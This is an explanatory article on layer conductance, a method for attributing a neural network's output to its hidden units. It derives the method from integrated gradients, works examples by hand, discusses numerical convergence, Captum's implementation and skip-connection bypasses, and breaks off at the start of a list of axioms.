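# Layer conductance: measuring how much each hidden unit contributes to a neural network's output

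## Hidden units, attribution and integrated gradients

Layer conductance measures how much each internal unit of a neural network contributes to the network's output on a particular input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), three researchers at Google, introduced it in *How Important Is a Neuron?* They described a unit's conductance informally as the flow of attribution through that unit. An attribution divides the network's output among the things that produced it. Conductance extends integrated gradients, an earlier method that divides the output among the inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence. Conductance divides the same total among the units of a layer inside the network.

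Researchers were already making claims about which internal units mattered to a prediction, usually based on how large a unit's value was. Dhamdhere and colleagues developed conductance because they thought this evidence could be misleading, even about whether a unit increased or decreased the output.

### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, or layers. Each number that it computes between input and output is a hidden unit, also known as a neuron, and the value that the unit takes on a given input is its activation. In the simplest kind of layer, a hidden unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.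 A network with one hidden layer then looks like this, with x the input, h the hidden units and z the output:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad z = hW_2 + b_2$$

Without the ReLU, the two lines would multiply out into a single linear formula, and the hidden layer would add nothing.

In a classifier, z holds one number per class, called a logit or pre-softmax score. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one, like probabilities. Explaining a prediction requires choosing one number to explain, and the choice between a logit and a softmax output matters because the softmax output also depends on the other classes' logits. For example, if two classes have logits 2 and 0, the softmax gives the first class 0.88. If the second logit drops to −2, the first class rises to 0.98, although its own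 logit has not changed. In their image experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues explained the pre-softmax score of the label that the network ranked highest. Below, F denotes the number being explained.

Image networks commonly use convolutional layers. A filter in such a layer is a group of hidden units that apply the same small set of weights at different positions in the image, so each unit responds to the same pattern in a different place. On a grid of 28 by 28 positions, one filter has 784 units. People studying image networks usually want to know about the pattern rather than its position, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the scores of all the units in a filter into a single score for the filter.

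Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every block of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes the feed-forward part as

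$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where g is a nonlinear function and the numbers that come out of g are the activations of the feed-forward neurons. Each activation sets how much of one particular vector, the neuron's own row of W_out, goes into the stream. Many recent models multiply two numbers together to get each activation, a "gated" design that *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) sets out for the models it studies. A gated activation can be negative, which a ReLU's never is. The same paper warns that "neuron" can also refer to a single dimension of any activation vector in the network, so it is worth checking which numbers a given study has scored.

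A transformer block adds its output to the vector it received rather than replacing it. This arrangement, called a skip connection or residual connection, lets information pass a block without going through any of its neurons. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that the connection also makes it harder to attribute later behaviour to individual feed-forward neurons, because the block's output is added to everything already in the vector.

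### What makes a unit fire, how strongly it fires, and whether it matters

Researchers ask three easily confused questions about a hidden unit. The first is which inputs raise its activation. A common way to find out is to alter an image step by step until the unit's activation is as high as it will go, and then look at the image. The second is how strongly the unit fires on a given input, which is its activation. The third is how much the unit matters to a given output. That depends on what the rest of the network does with the activation, which can't be determined from the image or the activation itself.

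Suppose a logit depends on two ReLU units. Unit A has activation 5 and weight 0 into the logit, and unit B has activation 0.5 and weight −4. A's activation is ten times B's, but A contributes nothing, while B lowers the logit by 2. Ranking the units by activation puts them in the wrong order. It also hides the sign of B's contribution, because ReLU activations are never negative. Dhamdhere and colleagues give this missing sign as one of their main objections to using activation as a measure of importance.

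Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2019) also distinguish a hidden unit's importance from its function. In the conference version of their paper, they state that all their claims are about importance and none are about interpretability, though they concede that people mostly want importance scores in order to work out what a unit does. A unit can have a large and correct importance score even when nobody knows what it responds to, and knowing a unit's function doesn't settle whether it matters, since it may contribute nothing to a given prediction.

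We could compute the importance of units A and B by multiplying each unit's activation by its weight, because only one linear step lies between them and the logit. With several nonlinear layers in between, there is no single weight to multiply by, and the natural substitute is the gradient.

### Why a gradient at one point can be zero although the input matters

The gradient of F with respect to an input feature, ∂F/∂x_i, is the rate at which F changes when x_i changes very slightly and the other features stay fixed. Standard software computes it for all features in one backward pass using the chain rule, which multiplies the rates of change along each path from the feature to the output and adds the products. In a linear model, the gradient is the feature's coefficient, and the coefficient times the feature's value is a sensible measure of contribution. Many researchers applied the same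 measure, gradient times feature value, to deep networks.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a very small example of how it goes wrong. Their network has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Suppose a network has a single input x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise from 0 because it is the only input. But the gradient there is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. This is usually called saturation. The input has already had its full effect, so a small further change does nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If two inputs differ in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

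A gradient with respect to a hidden unit has the same weakness, because it also describes only one point. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) adds that a hidden unit's activation times its gradient is prone to noisy fluctuations when computed locally.

### Baselines and integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting gradients along a whole path to the input, not only at the input itself. The path starts at the baseline, x′, a reference input that represents the absence of any signal. They justify using a baseline by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause already compare it, implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. For images they use a black picture. For text they use all-zero embeddings, an embedding being the vector that represents a word inside the network.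 No real sentence has such vectors, but they found that these worked well. They recommend a baseline on which F is close to zero, but say that a low score alone is not enough. Someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was exactly zero, and attributions measured from that picture might reflect the alteration.

Integrated gradients (IG) moves the input in a straight line from baseline to actual input and gives feature i the attribution

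$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution to x is 1, which is the full change in the output.

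A product of two inputs is more interesting, because neither achieves anything alone. Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, and at the point α of the line both inputs equal α. So

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and by the same sum x₂ receives 1/2 as well. Gradient times input at the endpoint would have given each of them 1, a total of 2 for an output that only rose by 1.

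The even split depends on the choice of baseline and path. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) attribute the same product from the baseline (1, 0) and get 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, since only x₂ changes. Both results are correct, because each is relative to a different baseline. Even from the baseline (0, 0), x₂ gets the full attribution if the path to (1, 1) raises x₁ first and then x₂, because the product stays at zero while x₁ changes.

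Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line mainly on grounds of symmetry, meaning that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should receive equal credit. They also claimed that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy a certain list of axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim was false as stated. It relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which assumes that costs never fall as demand grows, whereas a neural network's output can fall as its inputs grow. They repaired the result by adding an axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later found several sets of axioms that single out IG. IG is therefore unique only given a particular set of axioms.

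### Completeness

The attributions that IG produces add up to the change in output:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the rate at which F changes with α is the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the difference x_i − x′_i. Integrating that rate along the line gives the total change in F. The argument still holds for a ReLU network, despite its corners, because it needs gradients only almost everywhere along the line. In the product example, the two attributions of 1/2 add up to the change in output, 1 − 0.

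Completeness also lets analysts check for numerical error. In practice they approximate the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the integral, although a translation network needed between 100 and 1,000. For x₁·x₂, their summation rule with ten points gives each input 0.55, so the attributions total 1.1 instead of 1. With a hundred points the total is 1.01. If the total is too far from the change in the function's output, analysts raise m.

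Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features, so it is a weaker guarantee of quality than it sounds. A rule that assigned the entire change in output to the first pixel of every image would be complete. IG can also produce attributions that look wrong, because a feature that equals its baseline value doesn't change along the path and so always gets zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose black pixels get zero attribution against a black baseline even if the network used them to recognise the bird.

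### Ablation and correlation

Ablation is the usual way to test an importance score against the network's behaviour. The experimenter fixes a unit at zero or at its baseline value, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, instead mostly fix units at their average over a dataset. They caution that fixing units at zero, though simpler, may put the network into states unlike any that occur in ordinary use.

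Unlike attribution, ablation is an intervention. Sarpong and Commey stress that gradient-based attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions that studies rarely state. Ablation and attribution can also disagree when both are correct. Setting either input of x₁·x₂ to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so ablation assigns each input the full drop of 1, whereas IG gave each a half. Two units that depend on each other in this way will look more important under ablation than under any score that has to add up to the total.

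Studies often use Pearson's correlation coefficient to summarise how well a score agrees with the ablation results. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on scale, so if each score were half the size of the corresponding ablation effect, the correlation would still be perfect.

### From inputs to hidden units

The saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(1 − x). As x increases from 0 to 1, h falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 1. Both then stay constant as x increases to 2. All of the change in output passes through h, but h is zero at x = 2, so someone who inspected the network only at that point would conclude that h contributes nothing.

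A hidden unit's importance depends on how it changes between the baseline and the input, and on whether the output responds. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) illustrates this with a graph of the output and the rate of change of two kinds of neuron from baseline to input. A neuron that changes only where the output stays flat is unimportant for the prediction, however much it changes there. Conductance applies the same test to every unit in a layer, using the chain rule to split the change in output over each small step of IG's straight line among them. IG attributes the total change in output to the inputs, while conductance attributes it to the hidden units through which it passed.

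## How layer conductance is defined and computed

Conductance keeps IG's straight line from baseline to input and splits the gradient ∂F/∂x_i among the hidden units. If everything the network computes passes through a hidden layer with units y₁, y₂ and so on, the chain rule writes the gradient as a sum with one term for each unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_1}\,\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_2}\,\frac{\partial y_2}{\partial x_i} + \cdots$$

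Each term is the part of feature i's effect on the output that goes through one of the units. Dhamdhere and colleagues took the term for a single unit y and put it into the IG formula in place of the whole gradient:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^{\,y}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Both derivatives are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′), as in IG. The result is a per-input conductance, the part of unit y's contribution that comes from feature i.

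The factor x_i − x′_i is the distance the feature moves. The derivative ∂y/∂x_i is how fast the unit's activation changes with the feature, and ∂F/∂y is how fast the output changes with that activation while the layer's other units stay fixed. The formula multiplies the two derivatives at each point before averaging over the line, so a unit gets credit only at points where its activation is changing and changes in it affect the output.

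Adding up over all the input features gives the unit's total conductance:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues use "conductance" for both quantities. They rank units by the total and use the per-input version to find out what a unit responds to. For a photograph, they computed a filter's per-input conductance for every pixel, added up the colour channels and scaled the pixels by the result, which highlights the regions the filter was using. From here on, "conductance" alone means the total.

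A small linear network shows how the two fit together. Let y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and F = y₁ + 3y₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). All the derivatives are constants, so the integrals are trivial:

| | through y₁ | through y₂ | IG of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| from x₁ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| from x₂ | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| conductance of the unit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rows add up to the IG attributions and the columns to the conductances. Both sets of totals add up to 2, the change in the output. The conductance of y₂ is zero because x₁ raises it by exactly as much as x₂ lowers it. Each input has a larger effect through y₂ than through y₁, but the totals alone don't show this.

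The conductance of a filter, or of any other group of units in one layer, is the sum of its units' conductances. Positive and negative conductances can cancel within a filter, for example when a pattern supports the predicted class in one corner of the image and counts against it in another. Groups should not span layers, because the conductances in each layer already add up to the whole change in the output, and a sum over two successive layers would count that change twice.

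### A shortcut through the unit's own activation

Dhamdhere and colleagues first computed conductance directly from these formulas. In TensorFlow, this meant adding several gradient operations to the network. They reported that this approach "didn't scale very well", so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Computing conductance directly takes a lot of computation because each backward pass yields the gradients of only one number with respect to everything that came before it. The derivatives ∂y/∂x_i start from the hidden unit instead of the output, so a direct implementation needs another backward pass for every unit or filter it scores, at every point on the line. The image network in the 2018 paper had 5,484 filters, so with 50 points on the line, a single image would need about 274,000 backward passes.

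Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total doesn't require any of these extra passes. Their proof takes three steps. On a straight line, every input feature changes at a constant rate, so x_i − x′_i is the same thing as dx_i/dα. Because it is a constant, it can go inside the integral, and so can the sum over the inputs:

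$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\left(\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which y itself changes as α increases. So

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The formula no longer contains the individual inputs. It uses only the unit's activation, which we can record by running the network at successive points on the line, and the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. In the linear example above, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ is zero at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its rate of change is zero and its conductance is too.

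The new formula has the same form as path integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues defined to extend IG to paths of any shape. For a path γ, the attribution to feature i is the integral of ∂F/∂γ_i times dγ_i/dα over α. Shrikumar and colleagues let γ be the hidden layer's activations as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value. This induced path is usually curved or bent because the layers below are nonlinear. A unit whose activation rises and then returns to its baseline value can still have non-zero conductance if the output responded more strongly on the way up than on the way down.

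Shrikumar and colleagues call their formulation Neuron Integrated Gradients, and some later papers, including *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, use that name for the score. In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the idea as a different way to extend IG, one that treats the hidden layer as the network's input. This is a little misleading because the totals are identical. They note a few pages later that integrating along the induced path gives "precisely the conductance formula". However, the shortcut doesn't provide per-input conductances, so finding out which pixels a unit was using still requires the longer formula.

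### A network worked by hand

The following network has one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = 2x, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad F = \min(h_1 + h_2,\, 2)$$

The baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 1, so α equals x. At the baseline, both units and the output are zero. At the input, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and F = 2, because the output can't go above 2. The gradient of F with respect to either unit is 1 when h₁ + h₂ is below 2 and 0 when it is above 2.

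The line from 0 to 1 has three stretches:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | F | credit to h₁ | credit to h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | stays at 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | stays at 2 | 0 | 0 |

The conductance of h₁ is 1.5 and that of h₂ is 0.5, which add up to the total change of 2. IG can only attribute the whole change to x, since x is the only input.

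Neither unit gets credit for its full activation, because both keep rising after x = 0.75, when the output no longer changes. Half of h₂'s change and a quarter of h₁'s occur after that point and go uncredited. In the plane of the two activations, the induced path runs along the h₁ axis from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). A straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) would pass through different combinations of activations and divide the total of 2 differently between the units.

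The formula multiplies gradient and change at each point, and multiplying the average gradient by the total change instead can give the wrong answer. The average gradient over the whole line is 0.75 and h₂ changes by 1 in total, so this shortcut gives 0.75 for h₂ instead of the correct 0.5. For h₁, it gives the correct 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 because h₁ rises at a constant rate. Arora and colleagues make the same point about a technique closely related to conductance. They consider that technique a reasonable approximation as long as the unit changes by about the same amount at each step. They call conductance itself "arguably the most principled application of IG to internals", and regret that recent benchmarks have used subtly different scores in its place.

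### The algorithm

In a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so Shrikumar and colleagues replace it with a sum over n steps. Writing x^(k) for the point k/n of the way from baseline to input, they compute

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{\,y}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\,\Big(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\Big)$$

which is the gradient at the end of each step times the change in activation since the last one. As a procedure:

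1. Choose the output F, the hidden layer, the baseline x′ and the number of steps n.
2. Run the network on the baseline and store the activation of every unit in the layer.
3. Move the input 1/n of the way further along the line, run the network again and record the new activations.
4. Run a backward pass from F to the layer, which gives ∂F/∂y for every unit at this point.
5. For each unit, multiply this gradient by the change in activation since the previous point, and add the product to the unit's running total.
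6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the input reaches x. The running totals are the conductances.
7. Add up the totals and compare the result with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are too far apart, start again with a larger n.

This takes n + 1 forward passes and n backward passes, however many units the layer has. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of steps, as in ordinary IG, but the backward passes are slightly shorter because they can stop at the hidden layer. A backward pass that continues to an earlier layer also yields the gradients for the layers in between, so scoring several layers at once needs no additional passes. In a timing test by Shrikumar and colleagues, going from 10 steps to 100 only about doubled the running time, so fixed overheads must have taken up most of the time at 10 steps.

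### Numerical error and the convergence check

The worked network shows how the sum can go wrong. With ten steps, the algorithm evaluates the gradient at x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

| x | h₁ | h₂ | F | gradient | added to h₁ | added to h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
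| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | | | | | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The scores are 1.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8, but the output changed by 2. The whole 0.2 shortfall comes from the step from 0.7 to 0.8. The output rose from 1.8 to 2 in the first half of that step, but the algorithm used only the gradient at the end, where the output was already flat.

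Step 7 of the algorithm, a check that analysts also apply to IG, detects this error because the total score differs from the output's change by 10 per cent of that change. With 50 steps, the scores are 1.48 and 0.48, and the gap shrinks to 0.04, or 2 per cent. With 250 steps, it is 0.008.

Five times as many steps gave a fifth of the error, which is typical of this kind of sum. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) explains why this holds for path attributions in general. When the output's curvature is bounded, the sum of the squared step lengths limits the error. With n steps, each squared length is proportional to 1/n², so their sum is proportional to 1/n. The same paper notes that evaluating the gradient in the middle of each step, instead of at one end, can make the error shrink in proportion to 1/n² if the function is smooth. ReLU networks don't fully meet that condition because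 they have corners, like the one at x = 0.75.

The number of steps a network needs has to be found by testing. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps for ordinary IG on four families of language model. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the gap hardly changed beyond about 500 steps. Qwen's gap converged more slowly and varied more, so the study used 1,000 steps for Qwen. These figures are for attributions to inputs, but conductance is computed along the same line, so the same bends in the output affect its accuracy. Spacing the points differently can also help. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* mentions a variant called Integrated Decision Gradients, which takes most of its samples from the part of the line where the model's decision changes. In the worked example,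 that would mean few points beyond x = 0.75.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for ordinary IG, the gap equals the numerical error in the integral of the total. This justifies using the gap to measure how well the total has converged, but a small gap doesn't show that each unit's score is accurate. In the ten-step example, each unit's score is 0.1 too low, which is 7 per cent of the correct score for h₁ and 20 per cent for h₂.

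Errors in different units can also cancel. For example, if F = min(h₁, 1.5) − min(h₂, 1.5) and both hidden units equal 2x, the exact conductances between x = 0 and x = 1 are 1.5 and −1.5, but an approximation with ten steps gives 1.4 and −1.4. Both pairs sum to zero, which is also the change in the output, so the check doesn't detect the errors.

The obvious remedy is to double the number of points and see whether the individual scores change. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) does this for attributions inside a model of biological data, rather than rely on a "cancellation-sensitive total". It compares 16 points with 32 and goes on to 64 or 128 if necessary. It accepts the scores once their absolute changes add up to no more than about a thousandth of the sum of their absolute values. Of the four cases listed, three needed 32 points and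 one needed 64.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tracked how the total and the individual scores changed with the number of steps, for 16,384 routes through an image network and 1,012 images. With as few as eight steps, the total was within 1 per cent of the change in output. To check the individual scores, the paper compared the highest-ranked routes at each step count with those at 512 steps. At 64 steps, the lists overlapped by more than 90 per cent for the vast majority of images. This is reassuring for anyone who only needs the top of a ranking, but units with small scores are more prone to error, as h₂ was in the example.

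### Captum's LayerConductance

Many researchers use a library instead of writing this loop themselves. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, has a class, LayerConductance, that returns the conductance of every unit in a chosen layer. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026), for example, used it to score the blocks of vision-language models. Captum follows Shrikumar and colleagues' shortcut, with some differences that affect the conductance values.

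To compute layer conductance in Captum, the user supplies the model, the layer, the input and the index of the output to explain. If the user doesn't specify a baseline, Captum uses zeros. The example in Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation has a classifier that returns ten class probabilities and a convolutional layer with 12 filters on a grid of 32 by 32 positions. LayerConductance returns 12,288 scores per image, one per unit, and the user has to add up the 1,024 scores in each filter to get a score for that filter. Because this classifier returns probabilities, the scores divide up a probability. To explain a logit, the user has to pass in a version of the model that returns logits. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* recommends logits for attribution because they avoid the saturation that the softmax adds.

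Captum uses 50 steps by default, so it records the layer's activations and gradients at 51 points on the line. It multiplies the change in activation over each step by the gradient at the start of the step, whereas Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient at the end. On the worked network with ten equal steps, Captum's rule overestimates the scores instead of underestimating them, giving 1.6 and 0.6. It counts the step from 0.7 to 0.8 in full because the output is still rising at 0.7. Both rules converge to 1.5 and 0.5 as the number of steps grows.

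Captum offers five integration methods and defaults to Gauss–Legendre, a classical rule that places points more densely towards the ends of the line and assigns each point a weight. Used together, the points and weights are extremely accurate for smooth functions, but LayerConductance uses only the points. Its code looks up the function that would supply the weights and never calls it, because the differences in activation already take the place of step sizes. The default is therefore a simple start-of-step sum on an unevenly spaced grid, and users can't expect the usual accuracy of Gauss–Legendre. Similarly, the trapezoid option ordinarily averages the two ends of each step, but in LayerConductance it only determines where the points go.

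The points don't always reach the ends of the line. The positions for each method appear in the code of tdhook, another library, which adapted them from Captum. With the default of 50 steps, they work out as follows:

| method | first point | last point |
|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Legendre (default) | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| left | 0 | 0.980 |
| right | 0.020 | 1 |
| middle | 0.010 | 0.990 |
| trapezoid | 0 | 1 |

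Only the trapezoid option includes both the baseline and the input. The others leave out any change in activation before the first point or after the last. The default omits about a thousandth of the line, which hardly matters. The left and right options each omit about 2 per cent, so even a network whose output is exactly proportional to its input would get scores 2 per cent too low. Using fewer steps makes these gaps larger.

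Users can also choose between a layer's input and its output, with the output as the default. For a layer that applies a ReLU to each number separately, the choice makes no difference to the exact conductances. In the worked network, the ReLU's input, 2x − 1, rises from −1 to 1, while its output, h₂, rises only from 0 to 1. But the gradient with respect to the input is zero until x = 0.5, so both have a conductance of 0.5. The choice matters for a layer that mixes its inputs, such as one that multiplies them by a weight matrix, because its inputs and outputs are then different units with separate scores.

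By default, Captum processes all 51 points for every example in a single batch, so eight images become a batch of 408 inputs. The internal_batch_size setting can split this into smaller batches when memory is short. It must be at least twice the number of examples, presumably because each difference in activation is computed from two neighbouring points.

Captum reports the convergence error only if the user asks for it, as one number per example called delta. Delta is the sum of all the scores minus the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), so a positive delta means that the scores add up to more than that change. On the worked network, the default settings give about 1.52 for h₁ and 0.52 for h₂, with a delta of about +0.04, or 2 per cent of the output's change. Delta is in the units of F, so 0.04 would be negligible for a logit that changed by 20 but serious for a probability that changed by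 0.1.

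## What the proofs establish about conductance

Captum's delta is a useful check only because a layer's conductances should add up to the change in the output, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proved in a footnote in 2018. In the conference version, they also asked which properties an importance score for hidden units should have and how far those properties determine the score.

### Why a layer's conductances add up

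Write the network as F(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input into the layer's activations and g turns those activations into the output. Adding up the conductances of all the units y_j, and changing the order of the sums, gives

$$\sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,y_j}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)\,d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the bracketed expression is ∂F/∂x_i, so the right-hand side is the sum of the IG attributions. Because IG is complete, this sum equals F(x) − F(x′).

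Like IG's completeness, this result requires gradients at almost every point of the path, and they don't exist on a path that runs along a corner of the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Because x₁ and x₂ are equal along the whole line, the gradients don't exist anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

A hidden layer can have this problem even when the input doesn't. Suppose y₁ and y₂ both equal x, and F = max(y₁, y₂). Then F = x, and IG attributes the whole change to x. But the two activations are tied at every point, so neither unit has a well-defined conductance. Software still returns numbers, and they depend on how the maximum is written. If a program computes it as ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + y₂ and uses 0 as the gradient of the ReLU at its corner, y₂ gets all the credit. Swapping y₁ and y₂ in that formula gives y₁ all the credit,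 although the function is the same.

Ties like this can occur in image networks. Where part of a picture is one flat colour, a filter's units at neighbouring positions have identical activations at every step from a black baseline to the picture. If the next layer keeps only the largest activation in each small area, the credit goes to whichever tied unit the software selects. Adding up the scores in each filter removes the ambiguity, because the tied units belong to the same filter.

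### Routes that bypass the layer

Completeness also requires every route from input to output to pass through the layer. The form F(x) = g(h(x)) guarantees this, but a network with a skip connection may not have that form.

The function F = ReLU(x) + x has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x). As x moves from 0 to 1, F rises from 0 to 2. Over the same range, h rises from 0 to 1 and the gradient of F with respect to h is always 1, so the conductance of h is 1. The other half of the change in F comes from the x term, which doesn't pass through h.

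In general, if the output depends on the input both through the layer and directly, so that F(x) = g(h(x), x), the chain rule has an extra term:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_j \mathrm{Cond}^{\,y_j}(x) + \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The last derivative holds the layer's activations fixed, so it measures only the bypass. In the example, Captum's delta would stay close to −1 regardless of the number of steps. A delta that doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows may therefore come from a bypass instead of numerical error. The bypass can also offset the layer's contribution. With F = ReLU(x) − x, the unit's conductance is still 1, but the output doesn't change.

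In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the feed-forward neurons, so the conductances of one block's neurons add up only to the part of the output change that passes through them, which may be more or less than the whole. An analyst can account for the whole change by scoring the residual stream after the block, provided they include every dimension at every token, since later attention can read from any of them. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* states completeness for a layer without mentioning bypasses, but it scores the outputs of whole blocks, which in a transformer normally include the skip connection.

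Adding up neurons from several blocks doesn't solve the problem, even when the total looks right. Consider two small blocks in a row:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad r = x + h_1, \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(r), \quad F = r + h_2$$

As x goes from 0 to 1, F goes from 0 to 4. Four routes lead to the output, and each carries 1:

| route | change carried | counted in h₁ | counted in h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
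| past both units | 1 | no | no |
| through h₁ only | 1 | yes | no |
| through h₂ only | 1 | no | yes |
| through h₁, then h₂ | 1 | yes | yes |

Each unit has a conductance of 2, and the two add up to exactly 4. This is a coincidence, because the sum counts the route through both units twice and leaves out the route that bypasses both.

Lundstrom and colleagues note that the conductance formula extends to a sequence of neurons in several layers, which would give the route through h₁ and h₂ its own score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates routes differently when it measures how parts of a language model affect each other. The residual stream lets one part directly affect another many layers later. To isolate these direct effects, the method stops gradients from flowing through any part other than the source. In the small network, applying this method to h₁ would block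 the route through h₂ and leave h₁ with a score of 1.

### Four axioms and the paths they allow

In the conference version, Dhamdhere and colleagues list completeness as one of four axioms for scores of hidden units, again for a network of the form g(h(x)):

1. Linearity: if g is a weighted sum of two functions, each unit's score is the same weighted sum of its scores under those functions.
2. Insensitivity: a unit gets zero if g never responds to it.
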